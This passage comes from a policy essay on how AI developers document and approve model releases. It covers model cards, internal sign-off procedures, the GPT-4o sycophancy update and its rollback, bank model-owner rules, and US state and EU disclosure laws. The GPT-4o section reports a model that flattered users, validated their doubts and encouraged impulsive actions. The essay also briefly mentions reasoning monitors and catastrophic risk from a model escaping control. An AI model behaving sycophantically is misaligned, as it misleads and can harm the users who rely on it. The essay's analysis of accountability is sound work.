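The card also helps platforms plan. ROOST highlights the card's explanation of why precision, the share of flagged images that actually show abuse, can be very different in practice than in testing. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent ones. In a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it would flag 850 abuse images and one innocent image, for a precision of almost 99.9%. Now suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 100 show abuse. The same classifier would flag 85 of those and about 1,000 innocent images, so its precision would be roughly 8%. (These numbers are invented, not OpenAI's.) A platform that had seen only the test result might hire far too few reviewers, or report innocent users.

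A safety team can use the card to decide how suspicious an image must look before the classifier flags it, and how many people the team needs to review the results. The team can also see where the classifier is unreliable. ROOST notes that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

These assessments come from people with an interest in model cards. ROOST worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop. Camille François of ROOST co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues, as did Margaret Mitchell, who led the paper that proposed model cards. Their praise is specific enough to be useful, but it appeared only eight days after the card. It describes what safety teams can do with the information, and it is too early to know whether any child is safer as a result. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that greater transparency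 has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition, which gives some reason for hope.

Companies hesitate to publish model cards because admitting that a tool misses abuse may attract criticism or even legal liability, while a rival with a worse tool and no card attracts neither. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers". Its answer is to have Coop display a model card for every outside tool by default, even if all the fields are empty. A platform choosing between classifiers would then notice a missing card without relying on a journalist to report it.

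### When a buyer asks for a card

Buyers can put more direct pressure on a developer than critics because they can refuse to buy. OpenAI's *Model Card for GPT-4o* shows a government programme using this leverage. According to its opening note, OpenAI prepared the card for an emerging technology programme within FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services, and followed the programme's instructions. OpenAI drew on its public system card and other published material.

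This suggests that public agencies can get a card in a format that suits them with little work by the developer. It is weaker evidence that they learn anything new, since OpenAI was largely rearranging public information. The note also does not indicate whether officials used the card to make a decision. An agency could learn more by requesting details that public cards tend to omit, such as the exact snapshot it will receive and the office that approved it.

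### Comparing companies and finding who decided

A hospital choosing between two models would often find their cards hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words of cards and found that some concentrate on capabilities while others give more space to safety tests or the model's behaviour. Two companies may report results on the same benchmark but use different versions of it, give their models different tools or allow different amounts of reasoning. On some older benchmarks, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that small differences mean little.

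Developers have good reasons to write their own tests. An old benchmark may not cover a new danger, so requiring everyone to run the same tests could leave that danger unexamined. But developers who choose their own tests can also leave out unflattering ones, and a reader can't easily tell whether they have. Terms of service may also discourage customers from running their own comparisons. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model providers they examined either restricted benchmarking or prohibited some competitive uses in ways that might deter independent testers.

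No card in these episodes led to an individual being held to account. The British lawmakers directed their complaint at Google DeepMind, and a spokesperson replied for the company. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the decision to release GPT-4.1 without a card, but the published accounts do not identify who made that decision. The index ranks companies, so no individual received a low score.

The classifier's card comes a little closer to describing a decision than the title pages of the big system cards do. Its table of contents includes a section called "How we selected the launch classifier" but has no heading for who made the selection.

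## Who approves a release inside the company, and what record is left

When a company is deciding whether to release a model, staff usually gather evidence about it, and a reviewing body makes a recommendation. Someone with authority then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and may attach conditions such as stronger filters or a smaller group of first users. Finally, someone files a sign-off record of who approved what, when, and on what evidence.

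Outsiders usually learn much more about the evidence and the conditions than about the decision. For example, OpenAI published an unusual amount before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out new safeguards, including wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write as they work. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

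OpenAI's *Path to Astra* followed on 1 September, two days before the model's release. After more tests, the company had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which meant it needed stronger safeguards.

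Anyone can trace the evidence and the conditions in these documents. OpenAI has also promised to publish its safety findings with each frontier release. But finding that a model is dangerous without safeguards is different from deciding that the safeguards are good enough. An investigator would want to know who made that decision and what objections they had heard.

### What the written procedures require

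In the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company advises whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The group first reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the advice. The framework defines this as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, so a reader can't tell from the procedure alone who decided on a particular model.

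A committee of OpenAI's board oversees release decisions. In an update for the 2025 Paris summit on AI, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns. OpenAI had already announced that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The public therefore knows more about who could have delayed a release than about who approved it.

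OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. It explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, but OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported that by August the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's announcement of Astra's rating on 1 September still linked to the 2025 edition, so the company made its most serious cybersecurity rating so far under rules it had already decided to change.

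Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) identifies the decision-makers more precisely. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy centres on Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all the company's public models and some internal ones. Staff experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any plans to develop or deploy models. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

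The post of Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version of the policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy doesn't name the person who holds the post, but Anthropic has announced appointments separately. In October 2024 it said that Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, would take over. Someone investigating a release could use its date to identify who held the post at the time, provided that Anthropic announces every change.

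Google DeepMind and Microsoft are vaguer about who decides. Under the 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's danger thresholds can go on general release only after an "appropriate" governance body accepts the argument that the model is safe. The February edition named several councils as examples, including an AGI Safety Council, but did not assign the decision to any one of them. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, "or their delegates".

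| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | April 2025, under revision | July 2026 | 2025 | February 2025 |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, after internal criticism | Staff who prepare the safety case | Staff who assess the model |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate" governance body | Executive officers or their delegates |
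| Individual named in the procedure | No | No | No | No |
| What the public gets | Findings with each frontier release | Risk Reports with some redactions, plus system cards | Model cards | Capabilities, limits and risk level |
| What the approval covers | A model, though one card can assess two | All models in a Risk Report; a system card adds each new one | A model that has reached a threshold | A model |

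The procedures mostly apply to "models" and leave open whether an approval covers one snapshot or every later version under the same name. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card covers the preparedness assessment of both Astra and Sol in a single section. That may be efficient if the models are closely related, but the approver's file would still need to show which tests staff ran on which model.

### Which version Anthropic's approvers judged

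Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release, so new models often come out between reports. The August 2026 report covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Their system card had to explain how the new model changed the August assessment, so an investigator would need both documents to reconstruct the case for release.

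The approvers may see more detail than the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one model only as "Model 2", and the company's policy allows it to remove trade secrets from the public report. An outsider couldn't match "Model 2" to a model version without Anthropic's help, though an employee with the unredacted report presumably could.

Even with the right documents, it can be hard to tell which version supplied the evidence. In the September card, Anthropic begins its summary of catastrophic risks by saying it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, the card says that several scores on chemical and biological weapons come from an earlier snapshot without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic had a good reason to use the earlier snapshot, because refusals can hide what a model can do. But anyone who approved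 the release after reading only the summary could have been wrong about which version the experts had tested.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gives the fullest public account of how the company decided whether to release a particular model. Early signs in training worried staff enough that, for the first time, they held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread use inside the company. The model passed, and employees began using an early version on 24 February. The model then proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, so Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

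According to Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" of how the model affected the latest Risk Report. The decision to restrict the release was separate. A footnote explains that it did not stem from the requirements of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the card attributes it only to "we", so the officer's role in the decision that mattered most to customers is unclear. The corresponding passage in the September card does not mention the officer.

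Critics have also questioned when the release of Mythos Preview began. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than its predecessors. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this discussion was due when Anthropic gave launch partners access, several weeks before the public announcement. The post emphasises how much damage could have spread through those partners.

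Giving a few companies private access is not public deployment in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic could say so in reply. But the announced release was also limited to selected organisations, and the system card discusses the risks as if the requirement applied to that release. It is hard to justify treating the two groups differently on grounds of risk. Separate sign-offs for giving access to employees, then launch partners, then the other organisations would at least show who had approved each expansion.

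### What stays inside the company

A sign-off record can be useful even if outsiders never read it, because other people in the company can compare it with what happened. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, it had promised to share the report with all staff who had regular clearance, but as the company grew, it decided that some of the information was too sensitive for that. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

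In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. An internal report written at the time had already acknowledged the weak tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, though outsiders have only its word for that. Still, the company could check its conduct against an existing document instead of relying on memory. It responded by improving how it tracked compliance and doubling the interval between tests to six months.

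Records become more important when a company reorganises. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that it had done so in July 2026, while OpenAI said the team remained. Whichever account is right, an investigator can find the people who assessed a model if OpenAI's file on that release lists them. A file that lists only the team would be much less helpful.

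### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o after some of its own testers had expressed doubts, then withdrew it within days. The company described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had updated it several times without changing its name. The new version combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI's early view was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they had made the model sycophantic. The ratings in particular may have weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since people often like answers that agree with them.

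Before releases like this one, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, checked for serious safety problems, and asked experienced staff to talk to the model. It also ran A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated test results looked good, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

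But some of the staff who talked to it felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that decided whether a model could launch measured it. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than its testers' unease, largely because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

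The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon found that the model flattered them. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, saying the model could validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

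OpenAI's account is candid, since few companies would volunteer that they had overruled their own testers. But OpenAI wrote it after the update had failed and didn't identify who made the decision. By then, the people involved knew which warning had mattered, so they could easily have remembered the testers' doubts as clearer, or vaguer, than they had seemed at the time.

A sign-off record from 24 April would have preserved the testers' own words. If a tester wrote that the model agreed with everything, the approver missed a fairly specific warning. If the testers wrote only that the tone felt odd, the approver's choice looks more reasonable, and the main fault lies with whoever decided what to test.

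The record would also have shown what the approver was approving. Each change had looked good separately, so the approver might have seen favourable results for the parts and much less about the combined version. The record could have included a condition, such as an instruction to reverse the update if users reported a particular problem. OpenAI monitored the release, but its account doesn't show whether anyone had decided beforehand what would trigger a reversal.

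A record probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake, though. An honest approver could have written "tests positive, some concerns about tone" and released the model anyway, and OpenAI would still have had no test for sycophancy. The record would mainly have helped afterwards, when OpenAI had to work out what had gone wrong. It might also have helped beforehand, if having to write down a reason for overruling the testers had prompted the approver to ask them what "off" meant.

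OpenAI's own remedy was a partial step in this direction. The company promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it said it would announce future updates more readily. These promises would make the decision clearer inside the company, but OpenAI did not promise to publish who made it.

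### Model owners in banks

Banks had a system for making specific people responsible for models long before ChatGPT. They use statistical models to approve loans, value investments and decide how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the risks of such models. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7.

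Under the guidance, each model had an owner, usually in the part of the bank that used it. The owner was ultimately accountable for the model's use and performance. The owner had to make sure that others had validated and approved the model, report new or changed models, and give the validators the information they needed. The validators were supposed to be independent of the people who built or used the model, and to have enough standing in the bank to challenge them.

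The guidance also called for an inventory of models across the whole bank. It was to include models in use, in development or recently retired. An entry would describe, among other things:

- the model's purpose and any restrictions on its use;
- when the bank last updated it, and whether it was working properly;
- the people responsible for developing and validating it, by name;
- the dates of past and planned validation.

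This resembles a release certificate in many ways, but a bank's model owner remained responsible while the model was in use and had to report when it changed. By contrast, whoever approved GPT-4o's update on 24 April could have regarded the task as finished once the update went out. Continuing responsibility would suit AI models whose filters and prompts change after launch. Banks also kept retired models in the inventory for a time, which would help someone investigating a complaint about a version that users could no longer reach.

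A model's owner at the bank also answers for how the bank uses it, even if another company built it. Under the guidance, a bank that bought a model from a vendor still had to validate it and monitor its results. In the Calder case, the hospital could have appointed an owner for its referral summaries even though Calder trained the model and Millrace compressed it. That person would have had a reason, before a patient was hurt, to ask Millrace which version it was running.

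Banks keep these inventories for themselves and for their supervisors, who can examine them. A customer who is refused a loan can't look up the owner of the model that scored the application. Where the system works, it does so because an official with legal powers may ask to see an entry. An AI company could easily copy the format, but without an outside examiner it would rely on its own staff to notice false or outdated entries.

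The scale also differs. A bank can usually say what a credit model is for and compare its predictions with actual defaults. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, most of which its developer never hears about. An owner at OpenAI or Anthropic could reasonably answer for the tests, the safeguards and the decision to release, but not for every use in the way that a credit model's owner at a bank can.

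### Whether the record should name a person

One reason to name a person on the release record is that responsibility easily spreads out in a group. Testers may assume that the reviewing body will take up their doubts. The reviewing body only recommends, and the executive who decides may rely on its recommendation because it came from experts. Each has behaved reasonably, but nobody has asked whether the whole case for release is good enough. Naming one person on the record makes that person responsible for asking.

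People may also take more care over a decision they have to sign. The GPT-4o account makes this plausible, because the decision depended on how much weight to give a vague warning. An approver who expected to explain the choice later under their own name would have had more reason to spend an hour with the testers. But this is only one case, and the same person might have looked at the favourable numbers and signed with confidence.

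Scapegoating is the most serious danger. A company could assign the signature to a middle manager with no real power to delay a launch, then dismiss that manager when something goes wrong. The signer should be someone who can refuse, and the record should include the advice they received and any pressure to meet a date. This record can also protect the signer. If the approver of the GPT-4o update had received a summary that left out the testers' doubts, the file would show that the summary was at fault. Without a file, colleagues could later say they had given the approver a clear warning.

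This protection depends on the company keeping the whole file. An executive who controls the records could delete the objections and keep the signature. Sending a copy to people outside the chain of command makes that harder. Anthropic sensibly requires that the board and the Trust receive the internal criticism along with the Risk Report.

Defensive paperwork is probably a more common problem. People who fear blame may ask for tests that nobody needs, fill the record with warnings, or delay a useful repair because releasing it requires a signature and leaving the fault in place does not. A long record can also make the one important objection hard to find. The usual remedy is to keep the form short and require less for small changes. But OpenAI thought the GPT-4o update was minor, so a lighter procedure for minor updates might well have covered it. It would be safer to keep the form short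 for every release and require a full explanation whenever the approver overrules a tester or a reviewing body, however small the change seems.

Some release decisions are collective, because no single person at a large AI company understands the biology tests, the cybersecurity tests, the filters and the commercial case well enough to judge them all. If five people each contributed a necessary part of the judgement, one signature would misrepresent how the company reached it. The record can mostly solve this problem by listing who vouched for each part and who disagreed. It would still need to identify who had the final power to block the release, since the company released the model on somebody's authority.

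Executives sometimes put their names to release decisions in public. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Signing a decision to wait is easier than signing a decision to release, because few people will later ask who was responsible for the delay. The essay also announces a policy for future models, so it could not serve as a sign-off record for any one version.

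Anthropic's policy requires wider approval if the company concludes that its models are dangerous but wants to proceed, and the argument that competitors' models create much of the same danger anyway plays a major role in that decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then can't approve the Risk Report alone, and the board and the Trust must explicitly approve it too. That seems right for a decision about how much risk to impose on everyone else. But more people could later say that the decision wasn't really theirs, unless the minutes record how each of them voted.

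## What the law makes a developer file, publish or sign

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly choose how much of a release decision to write down and how much of that to publish. Three US states and the EU have passed laws that limit that choice. Depending on the law, a developer must publish a report with each new model, file a statement about who owns the company, or have someone sign a declaration. To judge how useful these records are, an investigator would need to know what identifies the version, whom the record names, who signs it and who can read it.

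### The report that accompanies a new model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That count includes later fine-tuning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

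A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys a new frontier model, or at the same time. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists seven things that the report must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to communicate with the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images;
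- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

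The list includes no snapshot identifier, hash or signatory. Read literally, it doesn't include the model's name either, although a developer could hardly write the report without it. The release date is the closest item to a version identifier. It would help an investigator distinguish two releases with the same name if the developer published a report for each, but it wouldn't help if the developer changed the filters or system prompt without publishing a new report.

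A general web form would probably satisfy the contact requirement, so the investigator in the Calder case might reach a help desk and have no way to find out who approved the model.

Developers can meet the whole duty with a system card or model card that contains the required information. SB 53 thus makes a common voluntary document compulsory for the largest models, but it does not require the dated snapshot or responsible individual that a release certificate would name. Both were missing from the opening pages of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cards compared earlier.

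SB 53's purpose partly explains this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, with companies disclosing their practices and public bodies checking what they disclose. Legislators with that aim would naturally ask for risk assessments first. But to check an assessment, a public body also has to know which snapshot the company assessed, and the company doesn't have to include that in its report.

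### When a developer owes a report

SB 53 improves on voluntary cards most clearly by setting a deadline tied to deployment. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, and described the release as a "preview". Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model once it lets an outside party use, copy or alter the model, or build it into other software. A preview that customers can use would therefore count as deployment if the model is above the computing threshold.

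OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model. The threshold also removes that defence, since a developer can no longer decide whether a model is frontier by comparing it with its own better ones. Still, a capable model trained with less computation needs no report, and outsiders usually don't know how much computation a company used.

Access for selected partners is harder to classify because the definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic's launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview received it for defensive security work, which looks more like use than evaluation. If the model was above the threshold, there is a good case that Anthropic owed a report when it gave them access, several weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic could answer that partners at that early stage were mostly helping it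 evaluate the model. The dispute over Anthropic's own policy depended on whether that access was "public", a word that does not appear in the California definition.

SB 53 also requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, without defining the term. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Outsiders can compare the company's conduct with this published rule, but two companies can set different thresholds. A rule based on a company's own expectations might not have required a report for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had thought minor.

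The framework must also describe how a large developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. Both descriptions concern the general procedure, so a company can comply by publishing rules that let its chief executive delegate the deployment decision, as OpenAI's do, without publicly recording who made the decision for a particular model.

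Anyone can read the framework and the transparency reports, except for redactions made to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute's publication rules do not require the developer to keep superseded editions online, so someone who wants to know what a report contained on release day may still need a saved copy.

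Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Officials could learn about a model from them before its release, but the law does not require the developer to identify the snapshot there either.

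New York will require the same report from 1 January 2027 under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The report has the same seven fields as California's, the same four summaries for large developers and the same allowance for system cards, so a developer with a compliant California report should have little to add. The two states' frameworks differ slightly, because New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes both the frameworks and the reports as identical.

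### New York's disclosure statement

New York goes further than California by requiring a filing about the company itself. Under section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The codified section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, matches the text of bill A9449 in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

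The statement must give the developer's identity and every name under which it does business, its principal address, and the address of each office in New York. It must also list the company's beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately hold an interest in it, even if the shares are in someone else's name. The threshold for listing them depends on the type of company:

| Type of company | Current owners to list | Former owners to list |
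|---|---|---|
| The developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held | Everyone with 5% or more | Everyone who held 5% or more in the previous five years |
| The ultimate parent, or the owner itself, is publicly traded | Everyone with 50% or more | None |

The list of former owners could help after an accident. The state would still have the name of an investor who controlled a private developer when it released a faulty model, even if the investor sold its stake a year later. If the developer had since listed its shares on a stock exchange, its next statement would probably be much shorter, because few listed companies have a shareholder who owns half the company.

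Finally, the developer must name a main contact and two alternates. The main contact is responsible for receiving and answering questions about the Act from the new oversight office or other public bodies. A junior lawyer could fill this role, and the requirement does not specify who is accountable for a release.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or if ownership of the frontier model is transferred. The transfer trigger is unusual because it is tied to the model as well as the company. If Calder sold Calder-7 to another firm, the statement would have to be renewed even if Calder's shareholders stayed the same.

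But the required fields do not include a list of models, so officials might learn from a renewal after the sale that something had changed, but not which model had moved or to whom. The duty might also not cover a firm that only bought Calder-7, because the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Another clause in section 1428 could still cover the buyer, since it refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure, though the Act never defines the second phrase. The office could clarify this in its rules.

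New York could ask each developer for a list of its models, with the current snapshot and the office-holder who approved each one, without a new law. Section 1428 lets the office decide what information the statement must contain, and a separate section lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency.

The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, but the Act expressly excludes the three contacts from it. The office may therefore be free to publish other parts of the statement, such as the owners, but it doesn't have to. The state's Department of Financial Services opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

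### Illinois and its start dates

Illinois has adopted both the transparency report and the disclosure statement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a timeline by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to public agencies. The report has the same fields as in California and New York, and the statement must include the same details as New York's. A large developer must renew the Illinois statement every year instead of every two years, and also after a transfer of the model or a material change. The developer files the statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which publishes its own list of filers.

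Summaries of these duties can leave it unclear when each one begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 as the start date for the disclosure statement and 2028 for the framework and audits. Elsewhere, the firm mentions transparency reports in a long sentence that opens with the 2028 date, so a developer could think it has an extra year before its first report.

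The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* suggests an earlier date for transparency reports. The subsection on these reports has no date of its own, so it should apply from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. The Act does set dates for other requirements: 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits, and 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements.

A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. A developer could therefore argue that it has nothing to summarise in 2027. This argument would rarely be worth making, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework and New York will from January.

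Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A system card can still serve as the report, but the format rule is in a separate paragraph, so a card published only as a page image would probably not comply. Researchers could use the machine-readable summaries to compare many developers automatically. They would have more trouble matching a summary to the model that answers a customer's request, because the statute does not require developers to disclose the name customers use to call the model.

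The only signature in the three states' records is an outside auditor's. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the lead auditor must sign the audit report. The public will therefore be able to learn who vouched for the company's compliance, unless the developer has grounds to redact the name. They will not be able to learn who approved any of the releases that the auditor reviewed.

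The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May, addressed who is responsible for a modified model. If an unaffiliated person made a modified version, the original developer would not be its frontier developer. That person would be its frontier developer only if they met the definition themselves. The enacted text includes neither provision.

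In the Calder case, the draft Act would not have made Calder responsible for the compressed copy. Millrace, which trained nothing, would almost certainly not have met the definition, so nobody would have owed a report on the model the hospital used. The enacted law is less clear. Millrace probably owes no report under it either, but the Act doesn't say whether Calder's duties extend to a copy that someone else has altered.

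### The EU's signed declaration

The EU's AI Act comes much closer to requiring a release certificate, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Before selling such a system or putting it into service, the provider must draw up an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47.

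Annex V of the Act sets out what goes into the declaration:

- the system's name and type, and any other unambiguous reference that allows people to identify and trace it;
- the name and address of the provider or, where relevant, its authorised representative;
- a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility;
- a statement that the system complies with the Act and with any other relevant EU law that calls for a declaration;
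- a statement of compliance with data protection law, if the system processes personal data;
- the technical standards that the provider used;
- details of the outside body that assessed the system, if there was one;
- the place and date of issue, with the signature, name and function of the person who signed and on whose behalf they did so.

The final item records the company, the signatory's name and their position. By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes legal responsibility for the system's compliance, so the signature doesn't shift that responsibility onto an employee. This partly addresses the worry about scapegoating. However, Annex V does not require the person with the power to stop a release to sign, so the signatory may still be a head of regulatory affairs who took no part in the decision to release.

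The "unambiguous reference" could be a version number, a snapshot name or a hash. A hash of every component would let investigators identify the exact build, but a provider might instead use a product number that covers many builds. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this must state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible for them. An official with both documents could trace a claim in the declaration to a particular test and person.

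A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. In Schnurr's example of the hospital with four AI systems, the recalibration of the surgical risk model fell within such a plan. That model's vendor must keep its declaration up to date, but the other vendors don't have to review theirs.

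If the hospital in the Calder case became the provider of a high-risk system, it would have to issue the declaration itself. Its signatory would be vouching for a system built on weights that Calder trained and Millrace compressed, so the hospital would have a strong reason to ask Millrace for a hash and test results before signing.

The provider keeps the declaration for ten years and gives national authorities a copy on request. Some declarations will also become public. Article 49 requires providers to register most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses before release, in an EU database that is mostly open to the public. Each entry includes the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and traceable reference, whether it is still on the market, and a copy of the declaration.

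Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section of the database, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers. Developers do not have to register AI in the database if it is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. The public may therefore be able to read the signed declaration for software that ranks job applicants, but not for the safety software in a lift.

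None of this is compulsory yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that relies on this exemption will need good version records to show that no such change has occurred.

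### General-purpose models in the EU

General-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra do not need a declaration of conformity in their own right. Since August 2025, their providers have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Providers can use the Model Documentation Form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to do this.

On the form, the provider gives its legal name, a unique identifier for the model, and a list of the publicly available versions that the document covers. If the model is a modified version of another company's, the provider has to name the original and, if there are several versions of it, the relevant one. The "model authenticity" field is for evidence of where the model came from and that it is genuine. The suggested evidence is a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers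 the model as a service.

For open models, this is the best identifier included in any of these legal records. Anyone with the files could check whether they had the version in the document. The web address is far weaker evidence, because the provider can change what runs there, just as it can with an alias. Most of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are available only as services, so the stronger evidence would often be missing for the models that matter most. The field also applies only "where available".

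The form is not a public record. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the information, and downstream companies can get the parts that concern them, but an injured patient can't request it. The Code encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information. If a provider published its hash, anyone could use it to check the provider's files. The form has no place for a signature or the name of whoever approved the release.

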